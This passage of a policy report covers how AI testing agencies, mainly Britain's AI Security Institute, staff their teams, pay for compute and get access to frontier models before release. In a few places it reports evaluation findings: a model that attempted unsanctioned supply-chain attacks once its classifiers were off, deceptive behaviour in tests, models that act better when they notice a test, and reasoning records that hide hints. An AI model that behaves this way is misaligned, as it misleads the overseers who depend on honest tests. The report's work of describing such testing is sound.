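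Shareholdings are easier to deal with because an agency can require staff to declare them and sell any that create a conflict. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Indian Express said it could soon be worth $900 billion. Shares worth £10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth about £2.25 million at that valuation, ignoring dilution by later investors.

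The sale removed the conflict, but few recruits could afford such a sacrifice. Mahmood says that divestment rules put off American AI experts too. US law already lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict, but it doesn't make up for the growth they lose. A junior engineer may only need to declare the shares and stay away from that company's models. But there are only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator who has to avoid one may miss a fifth of the work, and a manager with a conflict is much harder to replace.

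A cooling-off period delays an official's move to a company that might benefit from inside knowledge. *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* requires Britain's most senior officials to apply for approval of any new job they want to take within two years of leaving. The Civil Service Commission advises on these cases, while departments handle applications from lower grades themselves. Most of AISI's testers are in these lower grades, although they may know more about a company's unreleased model than a permanent secretary does.

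The Civil Service Commission published its first audit of departments' procedures for applying the rules in September 2026, and a review recommending ways to modernise the rules for senior officials followed in November. Cooling-off periods may deter AI researchers from taking government jobs, because a researcher who has to stay away from the field for a year afterwards may return three model generations behind.

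A shorter, paid break would be more attractive. Suppose AISI paid departing testers for six months, during which they could not join a company whose models they had tested. At the top salary, this would cost £72,500 per person. If a team of fifty served two-year terms, 25 would leave each year, and the total cost would be at most about £1.8 million a year, less than 3 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget. AISI could let them publish or teach during the break.

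### Dismissals and unequal pay

Fixed-term staff are easy to lose when policy changes, and the closure of 18F showed that a whole team can go at once. About 50,000 US federal employees in policy-related posts also lost the right to appeal against dismissal to an independent board in March 2026, and must now take complaints of retaliation to their own agency, according to The National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion article that strongly opposes the change.

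Mahmood, by contrast, argues that job protection makes managers hesitate to hire, because they can't easily dismiss people. This is plausible for ordinary jobs, but a tester may have to tell a minister that a popular company's model is dangerous, and testers who can lose their jobs for saying so will be more guarded in what they write. Governments could hire testers for short terms and protect them from dismissal until those terms end. They would also need to protect the managers, since the White House removed a new director of the American testing body after four days.

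Higher pay for specialists can cause resentment among the officials who work with them. At the level in AISI's advert, a researcher earns at least twice as much as a colleague on the same base salary without the allowance. Some of the institute's research engineers are paid at or near the level of a director, who in most departments manages many people. The Cabinet Office recommended a 2.5 per cent rise for senior civil servants in October 2025. One critic quoted in Civil Service World's *Senior civil servants should get 2.5% pay rise, Cabinet Office says* called the government's approach to pay unacceptable, but also wanted a system that could recruit and keep scarce specialists.

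A separate allowance is probably the least divisive way to pay technical staff more, because an agency can tie it to a published list of scarce skills and remove skills that stop being scarce. The agency should also pay the allowance to existing officials who learn a listed skill. Otherwise, its best staff have a reason to leave and reapply.

### Warning signs in staffing

The total number of vacancies doesn't show which skills an agency lacks. An agency with 95 of its 100 posts filled may still have a serious shortage if the five vacant posts are its only ones for biologists with clearance. Managers should record how long each specialist post stays empty, how many candidates refuse an offer, and why. If most refuse because of pay, a larger allowance may help, but if they take other jobs while waiting for vetting, the agency needs a faster process.

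Short tenure is more worrying among managers than among researchers on planned two-year terms. Several of AISI's leaders have changed. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, but by the end of November AISI named Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as its directors. Some of this turnover is normal for a three-year-old organisation, and Leung remains as vice-chair. It would be a bad sign if the next group of leaders left within a year, or if research stopped whenever one of them left.

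Contractors in permanent roles are often a sign that an agency has stopped trying to recruit. A contractor who has maintained the main testing software for two years is doing a staff job at a much higher price. Managers should look for contractors whom no staff member could replace within a month, starting with those who control test data or supervise other contractors.

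## Obtaining computing power

Testing AI models requires chips as well as staff. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, but even a government with an enormous supercomputer needs the developer's permission to test a closed one. An overseer therefore has to obtain compute in more than one way.

### What an overseer needs compute for

The simplest way to test a model is to call it through its developer's programming interface. The tester sends a task, and the company runs the model on its chips and charges for each token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making tests cheaper, running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars. Such tests cost more than ordinary questions because the model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and revising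 its work over dozens of steps, each of which needs at least one call to the model.

The agency needs to own or rent chips to test an open-weight model independently. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which is more than the combined fast memory of ten of the Nvidia chips in Britain's largest public AI computer. Some tests require both model calls and separate chips. One full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do AI research, costs over $300 in model calls and about $360 for the chip on which the agent runs its experiments.

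Safety research that alters a model, such as by retraining it to remove its safeguards, takes much more computing power, and training a new model takes even more.

| Use | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a company's model | One pass of SWE-bench Verified | Several hundred dollars |
| Running an open-weight model | 16 chips for two weeks | About 5,400 chip-hours |
| Research | One project on a national computer | 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours |
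| Training | DeepSeek's V3 model, 2024 | 2.8 million chip-hours |

The research figures come from *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals from UKRI, the British government's research funder. The call covers fields such as medicine and materials science, so its figures only suggest what safety research might use. The training figure is DeepSeek's own, as cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). It understates what training takes, because it leaves out the company's earlier experiments and because the frontier models of 2026 are far larger projects.

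### The cost of a test campaign

An agency can estimate the cost of a test campaign with a simple formula:

cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published figures that show how much it can cost to test a model on unsolved mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The maximum cost is therefore 68 × $300, or $20,400 per model, and $102,000 for the five models that Epoch tested.

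OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, mostly on the same problems but with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the total cost was over $220,000.

Those three extra problems matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous skill. Astra solved two of them in only one of three attempts. If a model succeeds a third of the time, a single attempt will miss the skill 67 per cent of the time, four attempts 20 per cent, and eight attempts 4 per cent, at eight times the cost of one. Epoch AI runs each problem four times for another set of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath* (2026). But extra attempts can also be wasted. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that Astra never solved. An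 agency should probably save repeated attempts for tasks where a single success would change what the government does.

Testers can also misjudge the cost per attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured Astra's spending at the price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's price. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Attempts that stopped at the supposed $300 limit had cost $545 to $572, and the researchers had to disallow one solution because it had cost $405. On these figures, Astra's benchmark run must have cost about $37,000, although they put it at roughly $20,000. Government testers who get a model before its release will often face the same problem, and they can avoid it by agreeing a price first or by setting the limit in tokens.

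Even a well-run campaign gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI may have used a better model, more compute or both. Either way, an outsider's $300 attempt was a poor guide to what the company could do a few weeks later.

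Answers to the Erdős problems are also unusually cheap to check, because a computer does it. If a biologist has to read each answer, the cost per attempt includes the biologist's time.

### How test costs are changing

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with data on how many tokens models used in tests of science, mathematics and programming. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

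Computing can get cheaper while the best scores get more expensive, because newer models do more work per question. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before. An agency can expect repeat tests of old capabilities to become very cheap, while each new frontier model costs more to test properly. If the agency keeps the same spending limit per attempt, its bills won't rise, but new models will score lower than they could, and the agency may wrongly conclude that they lack the skill.

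The size of the rise is uncertain because only seven models set records on the science test and five on the programming test. The programming data were too sparse to establish that prices for a given score had fallen at all. Gundlach and colleagues' most important finding for an agency's budget is that the overall cost of running these tests stayed flat or increased, even though tokens became cheaper.

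Testers can save some money by stopping attempts early when they seem likely to fail. The software in *EarlyEval* predicts from the first steps whether an attempt will succeed, and it substantially reduced token use on three sets of agent tasks without changing the models' rankings. This works well for routine comparisons, but it is riskier in a search for rare dangerous skills, because it could stop an attempt that would have succeeded later. One of Astra's proofs, for example, took 41 hours.

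### Sharing a public computer

A testing body can run open-weight models and do its own research on a national computer that it shares with scientists and companies. The table compares three working machines with one under construction.

| Machine | AI chips | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 from Nvidia | £225 million, plus £75 million to run it for five years | Fully open since July 2025 |
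| Next national supercomputer, Edinburgh | Supplier to be chosen | Up to £750 million | Service due in early 2028 |
| Aurora, Argonne National Laboratory, US | 63,744 from Intel | About $500 million | Open to researchers since January 2025 |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 from Nvidia | About €500 million, including running costs | Opened in September 2025 |

The cost figures for Isambard-AI come from TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*, and the chip count comes from the UK government. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful computer in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. It is part of the AI Research Resource, a national service that also includes Zenith, a machine in Cambridge.

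The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises the AI Security Institute (AISI) a dedicated share of this service to allocate as it likes. That share is valuable because, according to the roadmap, Britain's public research computers are routinely oversubscribed, and other programmes also have claims on them. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that some start-ups receive up to 1 million chip-hours each. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, so about 48 awards of that size would use a year's capacity. AISI's share will be safer if the government states it as a number of chip-hours, because managers can then see when another programme is using part of it.

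The United States has larger public machines, mostly in the Energy Department's laboratories. Besides Aurora, the department has El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which has about 44,000 AMD chips and is used mainly for nuclear weapons work. In October 2025 the department announced another machine for Argonne, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. These laboratories have staff with clearances and secure computers, so they are well suited to tests that draw on weapons knowledge. However, Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a computer's place in a published ranking doesn't show that it suits AI training or that outsiders can use it.

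American researchers outside the laboratories can apply to the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on federal machines with donations from companies, and owns no large computer itself. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits. A federal task force had recommended a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot began with a small fraction of that.

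By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with advice and training. JUPITER hosts one of them. Their main users are start-ups, small firms and researchers. If the EU AI Office wants to rely on them for urgent tests, it will therefore need a reserved share of their computing power, as AISI has.

### Buying or renting

The cost of a computer depends heavily on how much people use it:

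cost per used chip-hour = (purchase price + running costs) ÷ (chips × hours × share of hours used)

We assume that Isambard-AI will be worth nothing at the end of its life, that it costs £15 million a year to run regardless of use, and that the government pays no interest on the money.

| Assumed life | 40 per cent use | 80 per cent use |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | £3.14 | £1.57 |
| Three years | £4.71 | £2.36 |

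Halving the use of the chips nearly doubles the cost of each hour used, because the government pays nearly the same amount whether or not they are running. The cost also depends on the price the government negotiates. Assuming a five-year life and 80 per cent use, JUPITER's budget comes to about €0.60 per chip-hour, roughly a third of the figure for Isambard-AI, which uses the same family of chips. The two budgets may not cover the same things, but JUPITER's buyers also ordered more than four times as many chips, which may have lowered the price.

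Over five years, Isambard-AI costs about $1.69 for every chip-hour it could supply, used or not. A rental price of $3 per chip-hour was around the middle of what cloud companies charged for similar Nvidia chips in 2025. At that price, owning Isambard-AI is cheaper than renting if its chips are busy more than 56 per cent of the time. The threshold would rise to 84 per cent if the rental price fell to $2, and would fall to 42 per cent at $4.

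A testing agency could not keep such a machine busy on its own. A hundred tests of open-weight models a year, each using 16 chips for two weeks, would take about 1 per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity. Testing also comes in bursts, so the agency should rent or share computing power for most of this work. The strongest reason to buy is secrecy. An agency that uses classified knowledge to test models needs a small secure cluster of its own, even if the chips are idle for much of the year.

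The same choice arises with closed models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares paying a company for each request with paying for a dedicated copy of its model. It concludes that the dedicated copy is cheaper for heavy, steady use and more expensive for light use. A dedicated copy also helps testers because it doesn't change unexpectedly halfway through a test. The vendor can sometimes host it in a government-approved computing environment, so the test questions don't have to leave government control.

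The UK government has chosen to use its own supercomputers for training and critical work in the AI Research Resource, and to rent cloud capacity for sudden peaks in demand. It plans to spend over £1 billion on expanding the resource's capacity twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.

### Idle, outdated and late machines

Managers of a public computer can waste money by leaving chips idle, which raises the cost of each useful hour, or by trying to keep every chip busy, which makes urgent tests wait. The British government criticised its own earlier system for favouring full machines over the most valuable research. One solution is to fill the machine with ordinary research jobs but let the operator pause them when AISI has an urgent test. Researchers would lose some time, though most such jobs save their progress regularly and can resume.

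Chips also lose value quickly. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. If they are right, a government that buys a machine today could buy the same performance for about half the price two years later. That is a reason not to buy far more than an agency needs at the start. It doesn't justify waiting, because officials can't test this year's models on a computer that arrives in two years.

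Edinburgh's supercomputer has been repeatedly delayed. The Conservative government announced it in 2023 as an exascale machine, one that does at least a billion billion calculations a second. Labour shelved it after coming to power and reinstated it a year later, according to ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*. In July 2025 the government expected it to be running in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. EPCC reports that procurement began only at the end of July 2026, and it expects to name the supplier in early 2027.

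That timetable leaves little room for mistakes. Workers completed the frame of the building in September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* reports that builders hope to finish by the end of 2027, only a few months before users are due to start. UKRI decided to close the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than 12 months before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision inexplicable, but he saw one benefit in the slow progress, because it has given scientists time to adapt much of their software to the new machine's type of chip.

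Getting enough electricity can delay a project as much as politics can. The Edinburgh machine will have 24 megawatts available, about 14 times Edinburgh Airport's average use, and cooling and electrical equipment takes up around 70 per cent of the building that houses the computer hall. The site was a sensible choice partly because the university had installed a large enough power supply in 2020. A government without such a site may wait years for a grid connection. It can avoid the wait by renting computing power from a cloud company that already has a connection, though the rent will reflect the cost.

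### Relying on one chip supplier

Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use Nvidia chips, as does Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 of them. A government that relies on one supplier may have to accept that supplier's prices and wait its turn for chips. Its plans may also fail if the supplier's do. Argonne's Aurora was due in 2018 with a type of chip that Intel then cancelled. After a redesign and further delays, it opened to researchers about seven years late.

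Lu and colleagues recommend that governments diversify their hardware and software suppliers, and Britain has started to. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the service's partners. The government also plans to spend £400 million on newer kinds of chip, including £150 million on those for running trained models, according to *Британия вложит 750 млн фунтов в национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

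Buying chips from several makers creates extra work for engineers, who have written much AI software for Nvidia's chips and have to adapt it for others. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are also all American companies, so buying from all three gives Britain no protection against a change in American export rules. However, dependence on Nvidia is a fairly small problem for a testing body, and easier to reduce than dependence on the companies whose models it tests. A testing body needs few chips, can rent them from several companies, and can run many tests on old ones.

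### Credits from AI companies

AI companies sometimes give governments credits, which pay for a set amount of use of their models. According to figures in Eastern Eye, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits, twice what the government itself has committed. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since the companies set the prices used to value them.

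Credits fixed in pounds also buy less computing when prices rise. Astra costs about twice as much per token as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so a laboratory that switched to Astra would get about half as many tokens for its credits. Its scientists may also build their tools around the donors' models, and will then have to pay full price or rebuild the tools when the credits run out. These are ordinary commercial risks, and the lab may reasonably decide to accept them for £200 million of free computing.

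The risks are greater for an agency that tests the donor's own models. The number of attempts affects what testers find, so a company that limits free use can limit the findings without interfering in any test. A company that pays for the tests may also expect a say in which ones the agency runs. But it would be odd for taxpayers to pay OpenAI for access to the models being checked. AI developers could pay for testing, much as drug companies pay fees to medicines regulators.

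If an agency tested 15 models a year and ran ten campaigns on each, with each campaign costing as much as Epoch's $20,400 benchmark, the annual bill would be about $3.1 million. That is 3 to 4 per cent of AISI's annual budget of £66 million, so AISI could pay it without accepting any credits. It is about a fifth of the $15 million the American testing body can spend in 2026. If each campaign cost $220,000, as Epoch's repeated attempts did, the bill would be $33 million, over a third of AISI's budget and more than twice the American body's.

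Both agencies could pay for a first round of tests and have developers cover the expensive follow-up. A law or agreement could entitle each agency to a fixed number of tokens on every frontier model, for any test it chooses, with the same terms for every developer. Lawmakers could also charge developers a levy and give the money to the agencies, much as Gujarat's central fund paid auditors. The agencies could spend that money on their own chips or on a rival developer's models, which they can't do with one developer's credits.

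## Securing access to the models

An agency with chips and a budget for tokens can still test only the version of a model that the developer lets it use. By default, that is the public version, which has safeguards and becomes available only on the day of release. Pre-deployment access, or permission to test a model before its release, gives the agency more time. How much it can learn in that time depends on what else the developer lets it see.

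### Levels of access

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get the model to do | Whether a refusal hides a skill or a lack of one |
| Version with safeguards off | What the model can do, and what it attempts when nothing stops it | How the finished product behaves |
| Internal reasoning records | How the model approached a task, and whether it noticed the test | Whether the record matches what the model computed |
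| Weights | What retraining brings out, and what happens inside the model | How the developer trained it |
| Training information | Whether the training data contained the test questions | Whether the developer left anything out |
| Company staff | What the developer tried, and what worried its engineers | Whether the answers are complete |

AISI had the second kind of access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which testers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block unsanctioned activity, to see what the model would attempt without intervention.

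Developers sometimes object to such tests. When AISI described deceptive behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models in other tests, both companies replied that the test conditions did not represent normal use, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. The objection is reasonable, since customers don't get the version without safeguards, but someone who steals the model or gets round its safeguards has something close to it. Testers can measure how much the safeguards contribute by running the same tasks with and without them.

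Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full record may reveal that a model recognised a test and behaved better because of it, though the record can also mislead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Testers also need a log of actions when they evaluate agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, explains in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that an agent may book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way, which a check of the final booking would miss.

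An agency that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can test the model on its own machines with questions the developer can't see. It can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The agency can learn little from the weights about how the model was trained, however, so it still needs to read documents and talk to engineers. The FAA could have learned about the ten-second simulator result on the 737 MAX by interviewing the right Boeing employees.

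OpenAI has agreed to give access at most of these levels to four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will also see some unreleased models. A government could ask for the same access, since OpenAI has already agreed to give it to outsiders.

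### The British dispute

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release, but some did not keep to it. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the UK AI Safety Institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, and asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the need for companies' consent, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports.

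Access then improved, though the government disclosed little about it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary question on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered that the government gave no running commentary on models being tested.

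The US government showed in 2026 that it could interrupt access to frontier models. US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Business Standard describes the measure as a block on releasing the models to any foreign national.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model AISI had not received before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it (as relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic's announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*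 (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He pointed out that AISI had tested Astra before its release.

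On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", as Mint reports. This policy seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to Astra, unless the US government had finished reviewing Astra by then.

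The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately replied to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him saying that Britain had worked for weeks "to retain access", including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland.

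The best-documented parts of this story are Anthropic's announcement, de Zoete's letter and Narayan's speech. The evidence for the White House request comes from anonymous officials, though one of them, a British official, confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg. The evidence for the reversal is the Telegraph's report, which is consistent with Narayan's speech.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 23 days when Politico's report appeared. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Narayan's statement doesn't prove that either company had resumed sharing unreleased models or that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss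 of access.

AISI's skill had given companies a reason to cooperate. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and companies try to fix the problems they report, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This probably helped AISI get access to Astra with its classifiers off. But AISI could not insist on seeing Mythos 5.1, however skilled it was. On 9 September, while AISI still lacked access, Anthropic promised an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI's testing skills hadn't changed since the previous Anthropic release, so its exclusion had more to do with American policy than with the quality of its work.

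### The American basis for pre-release review

CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that by May 2026 the American testing body had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June President Trump set up a second route by signing Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, they would also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

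The government can access a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The White House reportedly asked for a similar sequence in September, with the government getting access before partners.

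The order is explicit that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Pillsbury. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Organisations on the left and the right wrote to ask for its release. Until the framework is published, outsiders can't check which models it covers or whether a developer gave the government its 30 days.

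Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned whether the framework was truly voluntary. The doubt is reasonable because a government that can use export controls to cut a company off from its foreign customers can pressure it to comply without a licensing law. But that pressure depends on who is in office, and it gives testers no right of access. The order's benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so tests for biological or chemical risks still depend on the voluntary agreements.

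### The EU's legal powers

The European Commission has had enforceable rights to information and access under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can first send a developer an information request, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. It can fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

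To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Weights and reasoning records don't appear in that phrase, so a developer might dispute a request for either. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

For now, the AI Office is better equipped to request information than to evaluate models. Lawyers and a few engineers can judge whether a document contains the information requested, but testing an unfamiliar model urgently requires an experienced team. Many of the office's planned staff don't test models, and its tender for technical help is small compared with AISI's budget. The office can probably enforce duties to document and report, but it will need contractors for most serious testing.

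The EU's AI Office may also lack access to the models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, around the time it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so a model shared with ENISA doesn't automatically reach the AI Office. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission probably had no right to demand it. In that case, the EU's legal powers would have secured no more access to Mythos 5.1 than the UK got by relying on goodwill.

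### Choosing a route

Voluntary agreements are quick, and they can reach unreleased models and forms of access that a legislature might not think of, but they last only as long as both sides want them to. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this. Its signatories agreed in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but hiring an auditor does not give government testers a right to see a company's models.

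A legal duty to provide access lasts longer than a voluntary agreement and treats every developer alike. It works best in the country where the developer is based, because the government there can enforce it before the company sells anything. Elsewhere it works mainly as a condition of sale, and the developer can avoid it by staying out of the market. The EU market is large enough that most developers will probably comply for ordinary products. A smaller country that set strict conditions might receive new models later than its neighbours.

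Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that large developers be required to pass a security review before winning federal contracts. According to CNA, the proposal covered companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The group also wanted Congress to create an enforcement office. A procurement condition can take effect without a new regulator, but it gives a government little leverage over a developer that earns little from government contracts.

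Agreements between governments deal most directly with what happened to Britain. If Washington reviews models first, a written agreement could give AISI access on a fixed day afterwards, or let it test alongside the American reviewers. Britain could offer its results and staff time in return. Neither government has published such terms since October, so an objection from another American official could cause the same problem again. Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

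### For and against compulsory access

Under a voluntary system, a developer that cooperates bears the cost of testing and may have to delay its release, while a rival that refuses can release its model sooner. Compulsory access removes that advantage. It also lets testers publish an unwelcome result without worrying that the developer will deny them access to the next model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs without any verifiable evidence.

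The most serious objection to government access is that the model's weights could be stolen. A trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive, and a thief who copied it could run it without safeguards indefinitely. Every agency that holds a copy gives thieves another place to attack. Governments have lost important secrets before. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

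Testers can do most of their work without a copy of the model's weights, however. They can query a version without safeguards that runs on the developer's servers, or examine the weights on a machine at the developer's premises. But the developer may then see the questions, which matters if they draw on classified weapons knowledge. Giving the state a copy would keep the questions secret, but the company would have to trust the state with its weights. A sealed computer that neither side can open alone might reduce this problem, but the technology needs more research. For now, a law could guarantee remote access to models without safeguards, and reserve copies of the weights for the few tests whose questions are secret.

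Trade secrets are a smaller but real problem. Medicines regulators hold confidential manufacturing methods, and the law punishes officials who leak them. AI testers are more likely than those officials to leave for a competitor of the company they oversee, and a training method is easy to remember. An agency should therefore give fewer people access to training information than to the model itself, and require a cooling-off period before those who see that information can join a competitor.

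A legal duty to provide access could also make developers less cooperative. A developer may have its lawyers supply only what the statute lists, whereas AISI's testers now talk to company engineers who want their help. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving companies free to share more. The minimum might be a version of the model without safeguards, full reasoning records and a fixed number of days for testing before release.

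The US has a good case for such a law because most of the leading developers are based there. In Britain, it would help against a developer that sells there but refuses to be tested. It would have done little in September, when the obstacle was apparently another government, so Britain's more urgent need is an agreement with Washington.

### Testing without a developer's permission

A state without early access can test a closed model from the day it goes on public sale. The state will learn what customers, including criminals, can do with the model, which is a large part of what ministers need to know. But these tests come too late to influence the release, and the developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to break the model's safeguards. A legislature could protect official testers from losing their accounts for such attempts.

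Testers can study open-weight models in much more depth than closed ones, because they can retrain them and examine their internal calculations without asking anyone's permission. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year on hacking, so testing them also gives a rough idea of what closed models could do half a year earlier. This is less useful for skills where AISI hasn't estimated the gap, and it can't show whether a particular company's safeguards work.

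Neither method works for a model like Mythos 5.1, which was available only to selected American organisations. Testers could assume it was at least as capable as its predecessor and prepare for that, but they could not measure any improvement. Meanwhile, they could do work that needs no early access, such as research on tracing AI agents and verifying their identity, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend for AISI.

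Allies can share their findings. In February 2025 the British government told Parliament that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and share its research with allies, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Pooling results spreads the cost and lets each country specialise. For a closed model, though, one of the allies must first have access, and the developer must let it share its findings. If Anthropic's account was right, no ally outside the US had any results on Mythos 5.1 to share when the model was released.

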